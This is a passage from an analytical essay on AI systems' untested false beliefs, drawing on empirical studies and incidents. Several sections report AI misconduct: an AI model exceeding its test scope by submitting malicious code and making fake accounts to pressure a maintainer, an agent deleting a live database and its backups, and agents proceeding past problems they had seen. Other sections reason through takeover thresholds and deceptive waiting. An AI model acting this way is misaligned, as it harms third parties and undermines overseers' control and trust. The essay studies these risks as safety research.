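These errors hardly show in normal play, because MuZero's learned habits steer its planning mostly toward moves it already tends to make, and its model is most accurate about those. He and colleagues removed this guidance by having MuZero consider all moves equally. Planning with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much worse than planning with a perfect model.

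MuZero's habits therefore protect it from its false beliefs, much as the parcel robot's habit of taking the main road would protect it if the market alley really were closed. These habits also limit how much MuZero can improve by planning. If its model wrongly predicts that an excellent strategy will do badly, more planning won't reveal the mistake. MuZero still improves because it keeps playing, and as its play changes, it gathers data about moves it used to avoid.

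He and colleagues studied only one program, and they warn that their results may not hold for systems that train their models differently. The games were also small enough for them to check every short sequence of moves, which nobody can do for a system that works in the open world.

### Do models decide by the credences they state?

The taxi models used their false beliefs as soon as they had to, but a belief can also go unused when it is needed. Suppose the parcel robot could talk and told us that Mill Lane ends at a wall, but then drove down it with a parcel for the canal. Its statement would be true, but changing what it says about the lane would change none of its routes. Asking it would also have taught us nothing about how it chose its route, since something else in the robot was making that choice.

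If language models are like this, feedback on either their statements or their decisions may not correct the other. But the false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted usually affected practical tasks such as writing code for an oven, so statements and actions are at least sometimes connected. Researchers have begun comparing models' stated credences with their decisions to find out how close the connection is.

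In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. The researchers used four medical problems, including heart disease and diabetes, with 200 patients for each. They tested DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's GPT-5, which they ran at two levels of reasoning effort.

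The researchers checked whether each model's stated credence contained all the information the model had used to judge whether a patient was ill. They did this without assuming they knew how bad the model considered a missed diagnosis or a false alarm. Suppose a model states a credence of 0.3 for each of 100 patients and diagnoses 40 of them as ill. If 0.3 reflects everything the model can tell about each patient, those 40 should be ill no more often than the other 60. But suppose 18 of the 40 are ill (45 per cent), and only 12 of the other 60 (20 per cent). The stated credences are right on average, but the model's decisions show that it had information about the patients that those credences left out.

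All 16 combinations of model and medical problem failed this test. To measure how badly, the researchers predicted which patients were ill from the stated credences alone, and then from the credences and decisions together. Adding the decisions reduced the error by an average of 15 per cent for Llama, but by only 5 or 6 per cent for the other models. For DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with little reasoning, the estimates were uncertain enough that the true average reduction could be zero.

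The researchers also checked whether decisions moved in the right direction as credences rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations. The evidence from six more was weaker but compatible with this pattern, and only Llama's decisions about children with fever clearly went against it. So the stated credences were incomplete, but they were usually related to what the models did.

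A model can act on its credences even if they are inconsistent with each other. Suppose half of all patients smoke, and a model has a credence of 0.4 that a smoker has heart disease and 0.2 that a non-smoker does. If it doesn't know whether a patient smokes, its credence that the patient has heart disease should be 0.3. Yamin and colleagues found that the models often broke rules of this kind, including models whose decisions matched their credences well.

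Passing all these tests would show only that a model behaves *as if* it held the credences it states. Yamin and colleagues point out that a model could also pass by deliberately stating false credences and choosing its decisions to match.

### One credence behind many answers

A single answer may be a poor measure of what a model believes, just as a person asked twice for a probability may say 60 per cent and then 70. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) therefore asked each model 16 different questions about the same uncertain fact and checked whether a single credence could account for all the answers.

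The experiments used 500 cases from each of three areas. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment had produced the higher average result. Each case came with three questions about how likely the fact was to be true and 13 that called for a decision.

Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, one decision was whether to accept a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point if not. With a credence of c, the bet is worth 4c − (1 − c) points on average, so it is worth taking if c is above 0.2. In another question, the model had to recommend screening if the chance of disease was at least 20 per cent. In a third, missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. All three have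 a threshold of 0.2, so a model that acts on a single credence should give the same answer to each.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the credence that best explained a model's answers to some of the questions, then used that estimate to predict the model's other answers. They scored the predictions by how often they correctly ordered pairs of cases in which the model had answered differently. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. For the most capable of the nine models, the scores ranged from about 0.8 to 0.95, while weaker models were much harder to predict.

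For the best models, asking for a probability gave more than 90 per cent of the improvement over guessing that came from working out a credence from all the other answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder examined in more detail, also kept close to the thresholds in its instructions. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make the same choice when it was worded differently.

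This agrees with the smaller gaps that Yamin and colleagues found for stronger models. It is good evidence that a capable model's stated credence usually helps predict its decisions, at least when the uncertain fact is the main thing it has to consider. Each of the 16 questions gave the model the relevant information and required one answer. Smolin and Wilder say that researchers still need to test whether credences predict behaviour equally well in other kinds of task. Their method can't detect permanently idle beliefs, and neither can the method that recovers a world model from an agent's choices.

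Another of their experiments shows that a model doesn't always start with a fixed credence on a question. They had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in every area, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, so two copies of the same model can reach different beliefs from the same facts.

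This may also explain some of the mismatch that Yamin and colleagues found. They obtained the credence and the decision in separate conversations, so the model's reasoning may have led to a slightly different credence in each. The decision would then contain information that the stated credence lacked, even if the model always acted on what it believed at the time.

### Walking into walls

Researchers can ask a model about its beliefs and also look for them inside its network. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did both with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model moved through a grid of 81 squares to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid as text, wrote some reasoning and chose one of four directions. The researchers analysed 3,194 steps.

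To estimate what the model believed about its position, they trained *probes*, small programs that read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. They then used the model's moves to estimate how much it valued reaching each square. These two estimates let them calculate the model's *regret*, how much worse it did by its own values than an agent that knew exactly where it was.

Regret has two parts. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.7 that it is on square A and 0.3 that it is on square B. Moving up is worth 10 from A and nothing from B, while moving left is worth nothing from A and 10 from B. By its own credences, the model should expect 7 from moving up and 3 from moving left. If it moves left, its expected regret is 7, the difference between that 3 and the 10 it could be sure of if it knew its position. Okcu and colleagues call 4 of this the *belief-action gap*, because the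 model could have expected 4 more by following its credences and moving up. The other 3 is the value of information, which even a model that followed its credences would lose by not knowing where it was.

They compared the moves the model chose after reasoning with those it chose when they made it answer immediately:

| Average over all steps | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
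| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning cut the belief-action gap by more than 40 per cent, although the probes' estimates of the model's position became less certain. So a clearer representation of its position doesn't seem to explain why the model chose better moves. Before reasoning, the gap was no smaller on the steps where the probes correctly identified the position, the key and the door.

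These numbers depend on a rough estimate of what the model valued. That estimate correctly predicted only 29 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after, while random guessing among four directions would be right 25 per cent of the time. Some of the model's apparent failures to act on its beliefs may therefore be errors in the estimate of its values, and some of the improvement after reasoning may have come from a better estimate.

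On three steps, the model tried to walk into a wall or another obstacle, but when the researchers asked about the square it had chosen, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. This is the clearest evidence, but three cases can't show how often this happens. The researchers also asked this separately from the original decision, so the question may have made the model work out something it hadn't considered when it moved.

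Probes have a different weakness, which is that they can find information in a network that the network may not use. Someone might be able to work out which streets the parcel robot had taken from the mud on its wheels, but the robot doesn't steer by the mud. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues found that a probe could read the current intersection correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, even in taxi models that lost their way after a detour.

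A better test is to change something inside the model and see whether its choices change. Okcu and colleagues could tell fairly well from one part of the network how settled the model was on a move. But when they altered the activity there to push the model towards a particular direction, it chose that direction only 3.6 per cent of the time, no better than with a random alteration. Replacing all the activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning redirected about 21 per cent of choices.

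Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. When the researchers gave the model reasoning it had written for a different decision, it put an average probability of at least 60 per cent on the move from that decision and less than 17 per cent on the move that fitted its actual position. Adding a sentence that recommended the model's second choice was often enough to make it switch. A correct belief about its surroundings therefore did little to stop the model from following bad written reasoning.

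The experiment used a small model in a small environment. Stronger models may well make fewer moves that conflict with what they can state, as the medical and betting studies suggest. But the experiment does show that a network can contain a fact, or provide it when asked, without that fact determining a relevant choice.

### An attack on real people

A more serious mismatch came to light in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access and ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs, in ways that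 affected real people and organizations.

In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). No real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations that could not affect anyone. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often.

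This comes close to directly testing whether a belief is idle. The researchers tried to change what the model believed about its target, and its behaviour did not improve. But the model may not have believed what it was told. It often concluded in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues judged its reasons for this invalid. It may have held that false belief while it worked and reached a different conclusion when simply asked. Smolin and Wilder's experiment shows that two copies of one model can come to different beliefs about the same case.

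The model may also have recognized that the person was real but put the task first, using its talk of a simulation as an excuse. Its true belief about the person would then have been idle because of its goals. Similarly, a parcel robot whose only goal is fast delivery may have an accurate map of every flower bed in the park and drive across them anyway. If the map were wrong, correcting it would not change the robot's route, because its goal doesn't depend on flowers. The model's invalid reasons fit either explanation, so they don't show whether it lacked the belief that the person was real or ignored it.

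The strongest models acted on what they could state in the studies of medical decisions and bets, but Mythos 5, also a very capable model, did not in AISI's test. Consistency in those simpler studies may tell us little about a case like this one, because their questions were entirely about the disease or the werewolf. In AISI's test, the model had a long task to finish, and whether its target was a real person had no bearing on whether it would succeed.

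Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5. They recommend that people who test AI systems treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

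## Can a false belief that has never been used do harm?

A simple argument seems to show that idle false beliefs are safe. Either a false belief affects none of an AI's choices and so can't do any harm, or it affects at least one and the results will lead the AI to correct it.

The first half is right about an agent's own permanently idle beliefs, such as the parcel robot's belief about the statue's date.

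The second half of the dilemma is much weaker. It fails for off-path beliefs, such as the one about the market alley. It fits the belief about Mill Lane better, since the robot will find the wall and correct its map as soon as it gets there. But by then the robot has already acted on its mistake, just as the taxi models' mistakes were discovered only when a detour made the models fail.

### A first use that can't be undone

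In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software for rental businesses. The agent, which worked in the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine job in *staging*, a separate copy of a system where programmers test changes. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and hadn't read the documentation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

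By the time the agent wrote its explanation, it knew that its guess was false, but this didn't bring back the data. (A model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, as Claude's account of its arithmetic was, so we can't be sure that the agent really made this guess beforehand.)

According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the head of PocketOS put more of the blame on the surrounding systems. The company's cloud provider, Railway, let a single command delete stored data without asking for confirmation, and the backups were in the same place as the data. If PocketOS had kept a recent backup elsewhere, the same false belief would have caused a much smaller loss. Whether a mistake can be undone depends on the agent's surroundings as well as its beliefs.

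*Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts chatbots, whose false statements people can often correct, with agents, which can use tools to turn the same mistake into an irreversible change. Mistakes also build on each other when an agent treats an unchecked assumption as settled and plans around it. If a job rests on ten independent assumptions, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent.

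Rare failures can add up across a whole world model. Suppose an AI has 1,000 untested beliefs. Each is 5 per cent likely to be false, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of facing a first use that can't be undone. If false beliefs are as likely as true ones to face such a use, and always fail when they do, we should expect 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5 irreversible failures a year. If the beliefs are also independent, the chance of at least one failure in the first year is about 39 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, but in this example the AI could go a year or two without trouble and still have about 50 dangerous false beliefs, because hardly any of them would have had a chance to do damage.

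The first use of a belief can be irreversible and still carry little risk. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is irreversible if the water contains a deadly poison. We drink anyway because poison is extremely unlikely. An AI's untested beliefs would likewise be safe enough if very few of them were false. But the risks add up, so each untested belief must be far more reliable if the AI relies on thousands of them than if it relies on one.

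An agent that survives its first failure may still not learn enough from it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of nine programming contracts. A model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining $1 if it then succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could do would make about 50 cents per contract offered.

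The models could see the results of their earlier contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon began to decline about half of its offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing. All the models still expected to succeed more than half the time, even after failing at half of their earlier tasks. Their decisions were roughly rational given those estimates, so most of their losses came from false beliefs about what they could do.

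### A belief about overpowering people

Some of an AI's beliefs would first be tested in an attempt to take control. In item 14 of the list that MIRI publishes, Yudkowsky discusses an AI that could kill or replace its programmers, an option he thinks "first gets evaluated for real" when the AI fully expects to defeat its creators. Before then, developers can only study imitations of the situation, so they can't observe what the AI would do with a real opportunity.

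The AI has a similar problem, since it has never made a real attempt either. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it values its present situation at 40, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It then expects to do better by attempting a takeover if it believes the chance of success is above 40%.

If the AI's real chance of success is 0.1 but its credence is 0.6, it will try and probably fail. People might then learn that it had dangerous goals, though even a failed attempt could do great damage. If its real chance is 0.9 but its credence is 0.2, it will hold back, and its mistake protects people. Holding back also keeps the mistake from being exposed, just as the parcel robot's mistake stays hidden while it avoids the alley.

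A patient AI could check many parts of its plan without attempting a takeover, for example by looking for weaknesses in computer systems or learning how quickly people respond to an intrusion. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has already concluded that waiting another month is unlikely to change its mind. A false belief that survived so much checking would have to concern something that only the attempt could reveal, such as how people would react once they knew about it.

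Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested overestimated its chance of success at programming tasks, which suggests that failed takeover attempts are more likely than excessive restraint. But this evidence is weak, because the models were from 2025 or earlier and training gives a model far more experience of writing programs than of overpowering people.

### When other people act on the belief

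The dilemma also leaves out harm to anyone other than the agent. Suppose the fire service copies the parcel robot's map, and a fire engine on its way to the canal follows Mill Lane to the wall. The robot never goes there, so the belief remains idle for the robot even though it has delayed a fire engine. The robot's map stays wrong unless somebody tells its makers about the wall.

An AI's false belief can mislead people in much the same way, as when the tourist believes the robot's wrong date for the statue. The belief determines what the AI says, so it isn't strictly idle, but it can still go untested.

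In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham decided that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. After public criticism, the group asked West Midlands Police for a written report so that it could reconsider. The report mentioned a November 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) says that an interviewee traced the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool. The chief constable had told Cooke that the force used no AI tools to prepare the report.

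The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that a Copilot query was also the source of some key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. Senior officers repeated these claims without basic checks.

The group had decided on the original ban eight days before the meeting for which the police wrote the report, so the invented match doesn't explain that decision. Cooke also concludes that confirmation bias influenced the police. But the false answer still reached people who were making a serious decision, and none of Copilot's own actions failed because of it. Copilot may have had no settled belief about the match, since a model can invent a detail when it has to answer. Reporters and inspectors exposed the error over the following weeks. A model could learn from what they published only if its developers later trained it on those texts or it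 found them in a search.

The harm can also appear long after the conversation. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, doctors in August 2025 described a 60-year-old man who had poisoned himself by using sodium bromide in place of table salt for three months. He had started after asking ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. The doctors could not verify what ChatGPT had told him, as BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes. But if ChatGPT did recommend bromide, a rating at the end of the conversation would not have revealed the mistake, because the man had not yet become ill.

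Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how much such early ratings can miss. They trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given straight after each conversation. For another, a language model first simulated what the customer would buy and whether it would meet their needs, and the rating came afterwards. Language models also played the customers during training. The researchers then had 200 people try the two chatbots:

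| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings said two products had the high screen resolution the customer wanted, but neither did.

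The chatbots had access to the correct details of every product, so this experiment didn't test false beliefs. Still, a chatbot that believed the screens had a high resolution would have received the same good ratings.

Simulated outcomes are only a partial remedy. Liang and colleagues argue that simulation helps even when it contains errors, because the chatbot can't influence those errors and gains nothing by misleading the customer. But if the simulating model shares the chatbot's false belief about a product, it will predict a satisfied customer, and training will reward the false advice.

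### Can an AI's ignorance protect people?

An AI that wrongly thinks it can't escape or take control may never try. Barkan and colleagues think that a less extreme kind of ignorance, models' poor knowledge of their own abilities, currently limits the risk from several kinds of misalignment. In a related example of theirs, someone tells an agent to carry out a cyberattack. A failed step could alert the defenders, so an agent that can't tell which steps will fail is less dangerous. But Barkan and colleagues warn that models could quickly become better at predicting their own success.

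Developers can also keep a model ignorant on purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to dangerous biology from their models' training data. The models did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests, and they resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about it. But the models could use the information if it was supplied in the prompt, as a search tool might do, so filtering gives little protection once a model can look things up.

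Protection by ignorance may end without warning because a credence can change gradually without affecting behaviour until it crosses a threshold. The AI with a decision threshold of 0.4 holds back at credences of 0.2 and 0.39 but makes its attempt at 0.41. Anyone who watched only its behaviour would see no change as its credence rose from 0.2 to 0.39, and a single new document could then take it past the threshold.

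A record of good behaviour does little to distinguish an AI that would never harm people from one that would but doesn't yet expect to succeed, because both may behave in exactly the same way. Developers could ask the AI how likely it thinks it is to succeed, since a capable model's stated credence usually predicts its decisions in simple tests. But an AI that was waiting for an opportunity would have a reason to lie.

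Developers may also remove the protection themselves. An AI that overestimates its abilities can fail at its tasks, so developers have good reason to train it to judge more accurately whether its plans will work. That training may also make it better at judging whether harmful plans will work.

### How far does caution reach?

Optimists can reply that an AI only has to notice when it is relying on something it hasn't checked, not know which of its beliefs are false. If reading the documentation costs $1 and a wrong guess would lose $10,000, an agent that is 99.9 per cent sure of its guess should still read it.

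Tests suggest that models often fall short of this. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for one detail, such as missing information or conflicting instructions, that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask a question.

On average, the models handled 80.6 per cent of the first versions correctly but only 59.1 per cent of the second. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. An agent choosing at random would get both right in at most 25 per cent.

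The models were no more careful when their actions would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5 per cent of those tasks, compared with 61.8 per cent of tasks that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In tasks where the problem came to light only after the agent had started work, 74 per cent of the failures were cases where the agent had seen the problem and went ahead anyway.

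The study doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, and models can improve at holding back. Claude Opus 4.7 held back correctly 79 per cent of the time and was the only model that did better at holding back than at going ahead. But Liu and colleagues found that models that improved at tasks did not reliably improve at recognizing when to stop, so developers probably have to train caution separately.

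Caution also depends on doubt, and an agent may have too little of it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents how likely it was that they had completed a task correctly. Agents based on Google's Gemini gave an average estimate of 77 per cent, but they had completed only 22 per cent of the tasks correctly. Estimates tended to be most accurate when agents were told to look for bugs in their work, but the agents were still overconfident.

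### Simulation and gradual deployment

People can also test an AI's beliefs before anything important depends on them. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* gives the moon landing as an example of a complex project that succeeded on the first try. Engineers usually manage this by working first in safer situations that are similar enough for them to learn what they need to know. The parcel robot's makers could do the same by giving it canal parcels in a simulated city.

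However, the simulation can expose the false belief only if it is accurate on that point. If the makers build it from the robot's own map, the simulated Mill Lane will also run through to the canal, and the robot will pass the test. A rehearsal would have prevented the PocketOS deletion only if it had copied how the real system stored its backups and granted access to its data.

Yudkowsky doubts that rehearsals will work for very powerful AI. He argues that greater intelligence gives an AI new options, so some problems may not appear in weaker systems. He expects that training an AI not to seize control in a simplified setting would produce shallow fixes that would break in a much more intelligent system. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* treats whether such rehearsals can work as the central question. Some failures are final, but that alone doesn't show that safer tests can't teach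 us enough to avoid them.

Some optimists would use false beliefs to make these tests more revealing. Developers could give an AI a simulated chance to escape. If the AI believed the chance was real and tried to escape, the attempt would expose its goals without putting anyone at risk. But the test works only if the AI can't recognize it. An AI that expects such tests might also mistake a real target for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 may have done in the AI Security Institute's test.

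Developers can deploy an agent gradually to limit the damage from a first use, rather than try to predict it. They can start with a few users and low stakes, keep backups out of the agent's reach and require a person to approve anything irreversible. In the example with 1,000 untested beliefs, precautions that cut the yearly chance of an irreversible first use from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce the expected failures from 0.5 a year to 0.05. The precautions would not correct any of the beliefs, but people could repair most of the first failures.

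But a small trial can easily miss a rare mistake. If a false belief matters in one task out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. Over a million tasks, it would matter about 100 times unless someone corrected it after the first few failures. Trials also miss harm that appears only after they end, such as the harm from taking bromide for three months.

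If an AI believes it could overpower people, gradual deployment helps only while that belief is false. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* therefore recommends keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could ever overpower it. This is harder to ensure against a group of AIs that could work together, because people may come to depend on some AIs to control the others. The essay also warns that people may not know when an AI first becomes able to take over, so developers could give it that power in what looks like another small step.

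## What if an AI's goals depend on facts it cannot check?

Suppose two AI systems run the farms of two countries. Both aim to reduce suffering, and they make the same predictions about every observation. If a beetle injures a leg, both predict the same limp, nerve signals and recovery. But the first AI has a credence of 0.9 that insects suffer, and the second has a credence of 0.01.

When a pest attacks the crops, each AI can spray a poison that slowly kills 10 billion insects, or put up nets that harm none. Paying for the nets means cutting a hospital's budget, which gives patients 1,000 more days of pain in total. Suppose that if insects suffer at all, each poisoned insect suffers a millionth as much as a person does in a day of pain. If insects do suffer, the poison then does as much harm as 10,000 days of human pain. An AI with a credence of c that insects suffer therefore expects the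 equivalent of 10,000c days of human pain from the poison and 1,000 from the nets. The poison has the greater expected harm when c is above 0.1, so the first AI puts up nets and the second sprays.

One of the two AIs is making a serious mistake. If insects suffer, the second AI's poison causes 9,000 more days of pain than nets would have. If they don't, the first AI's nets cause 1,000 more days of pain than poison would have. In this example every observation is equally likely whether or not insects suffer, so nothing the AIs see can change either credence or show which of them is wrong.

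The second AI couldn't correct its belief about insects by trying the other option. The parcel robot could find out about the market alley by driving into it, but if the second AI tried nets, it would learn only how well they keep out pests. Yet its belief guides its choice, which determines what happens to billions of animals. Learning the truth would also be valuable. An AI with a credence of 0.5 would put up nets and expect 1,000 days of pain. If it could learn the truth first, it would need nets only half the time, for an average of 500 days.

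Two AIs with credences of 0.2 and 0.9 would both choose nets, so some disagreements of this kind don't affect what an AI does. But the threshold depends on how much a poisoned insect suffers, which nobody can check either. If it suffers only a ten-millionth as much as a person does in a day of pain, the poison does no more harm than the nets, and even an AI certain that insects suffer would have no reason to prefer nets.

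Real biology may help more than this, because scientists can compare insects' nerves and behaviour with those of animals that almost everyone thinks feel pain. But the comparison is evidence about suffering only if we assume something about which nerves or behaviour go with feelings. Two AIs could agree on all the facts about insects' nerves and behaviour and still disagree about that assumption.

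People already disagree in this way about AI systems. As of 2026, Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that harm to them would matter for their own sake. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer.

### Caring about what nobody can observe

Designers could try to avoid such questions by giving an AI a goal that refers only to its own observations. AIXI has such a goal, since it tries to maximize the rewards it receives. But de Blanc (2011) objects in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that people build agents to change the world, and that a reward signal only stands in for those changes. The delivery robot whose goal is to get scans can get them without delivering a parcel.

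People also care about things they will never observe. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the example of someone who went missing ten years ago. We may hope they are living happily somewhere, but never find out whether they are.

Wentworth models a person as an ideal reasoner whose world model consists of variables linked by cause and effect. The reasoner observes a few of these variables, such as the light that reaches its eyes, and infers the others, such as whether a smiling stranger is happy. It wants the stranger to really be happy, but its choices can depend only on its estimate. Its choices therefore reveal nothing about errors in that estimate. They also can't show how much it cares about people it will never affect.

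This is a problem when an AI learns its goals from people's judgements. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide that the pictures don't show, so people rank it about as high as a world without a genocide. They rank worlds low when they see mass graves, usually in pictures of news broadcasts. The AI may conclude that people object to genocide only when it appears in the news.

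Something similar could happen with the farms. If the people who rate an AI's plans believe that insects feel nothing, they will approve of the poison, and training will reward the AI for choosing it. Delaying the ratings helped with the shopping chatbots because the customers eventually found out what they had bought, but it wouldn't help here because the raters will never find out what the insects felt.

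### When a better world model unsettles a goal

Wentworth adds that some things people care about may not exist. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, and it isn't clear what an AI should do for that person if there are no ghosts. De Blanc studies what happens when an agent discovers that its own goal refers to something that doesn't exist. He calls this an *ontological crisis* because it arises from a change in the agent's *ontology*, its model of what the world contains.

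In his first example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Later it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its new model is more accurate, but its goal refers to something the model may not contain.

De Blanc suggests translating the goal from the old model into the new one, and tests the idea on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program looks for the translation that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. In the best of ten runs, the right end of the new corridor corresponds to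 the right end of the old one, so the agent should go there, as most of us would expect.

The new middle place is harder to translate. The program matches it to the two inner places of the old corridor with nearly equal probabilities, 0.503 and 0.496. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the agent would still give that place full value, but it would now value the middle place about half as much. It could instead have given the middle place full value or none. The map of the corridor is the same in all three cases, so the agent cannot tell from anything it observes there which version of the goal is right.

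The goal of reducing suffering could run into the same problem. An AI might start with a simple model in which every animal has a level of suffering, then replace it with a detailed model of nerve cells. Nothing in the new model is labelled "suffering". The AI could count as suffering every signal that makes an animal pull away from harm, or only those that also affect its behaviour for hours afterwards. The two rules might give the same results for people and dogs but different results for beetles. With more biology, the AI would learn which signals beetles have, but not which rule to use.

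De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, says it would take too much computing power for large models, and hopes others will find better ones. The problem he describes adds a difficulty to Yudkowsky's point that reality corrects beliefs but not goals, because correcting an agent's beliefs can also make it unclear what its goal means.

### Philosophy without feedback

Wei Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question, such as whether our moral concern should extend to insects. He compares it to a computer that can revise its answer any number of times. The computer may eventually settle on the right answer, but an observer can't tell whether its current answer is final, whereas in mathematics a proof can settle the question.

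Dai argues in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that a good long-term future depends on getting many such questions right. One plan he discusses is to stop technological progress before people settle space and then spend thousands or millions of years on the questions. Another relies on AIs that do what their users want, and on enough of those users caring about finding the right answers. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says he is most optimistic about the second plan, though he is very uncertain.

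In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith thinks we can leave many of these questions until later. An AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to recognize that it shouldn't kill everyone, and it can often ask people when it is unsure. He is more worried about manipulation. Suppose an AI wants to advise people without manipulating them, but knows that whether they agree to a plan will depend on how it describes the plan. It could ask them which description is fairer, but the way it asked might also affect their answer. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of manipulation could influence people in this way for years while believing it respected their choices.

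Carlsmith also thinks ethics may be harder to check than other subjects with slow feedback. We can't yet grade a forecast about 2040, but we can grade older forecasts made with the same method. In ethics, we can observe which views people come to agree on, but we can't tell from this whether those views are right.

If feedback can't settle a question, the answer an AI reaches depends heavily on its standards of evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists these standards, under the heading of epistemology, among the things designers would have to choose for an AI, along with its goals. *Can AI do philosophy?*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes the researcher Carl Shulman's plan for making this choice. Developers would train several AIs that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to simplicity or intuition. They would see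 which AI did best on questions whose answers they could check, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then trust that AI on the other questions.

The plan should weed out careless reasoners, but it gives no way to choose between AIs that do equally well. The two farm managers would get the same score on every question anyone could check. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the plan might fail because finding the right answers to moral questions may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

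Even so, Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that correctly answer important moral questions. One reason is that people already seem to know many things they can't check, such as that the universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution didn't select us for this ability, so an AI might also gain it as a by-product of general intelligence. The example is less encouraging about whether an AI could work out what insects feel. A preference for simple explanations may be enough to reject the five-minute universe, but it isn't obvious which view about a beetle's feelings is simpler.

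### Is the disagreement about facts?

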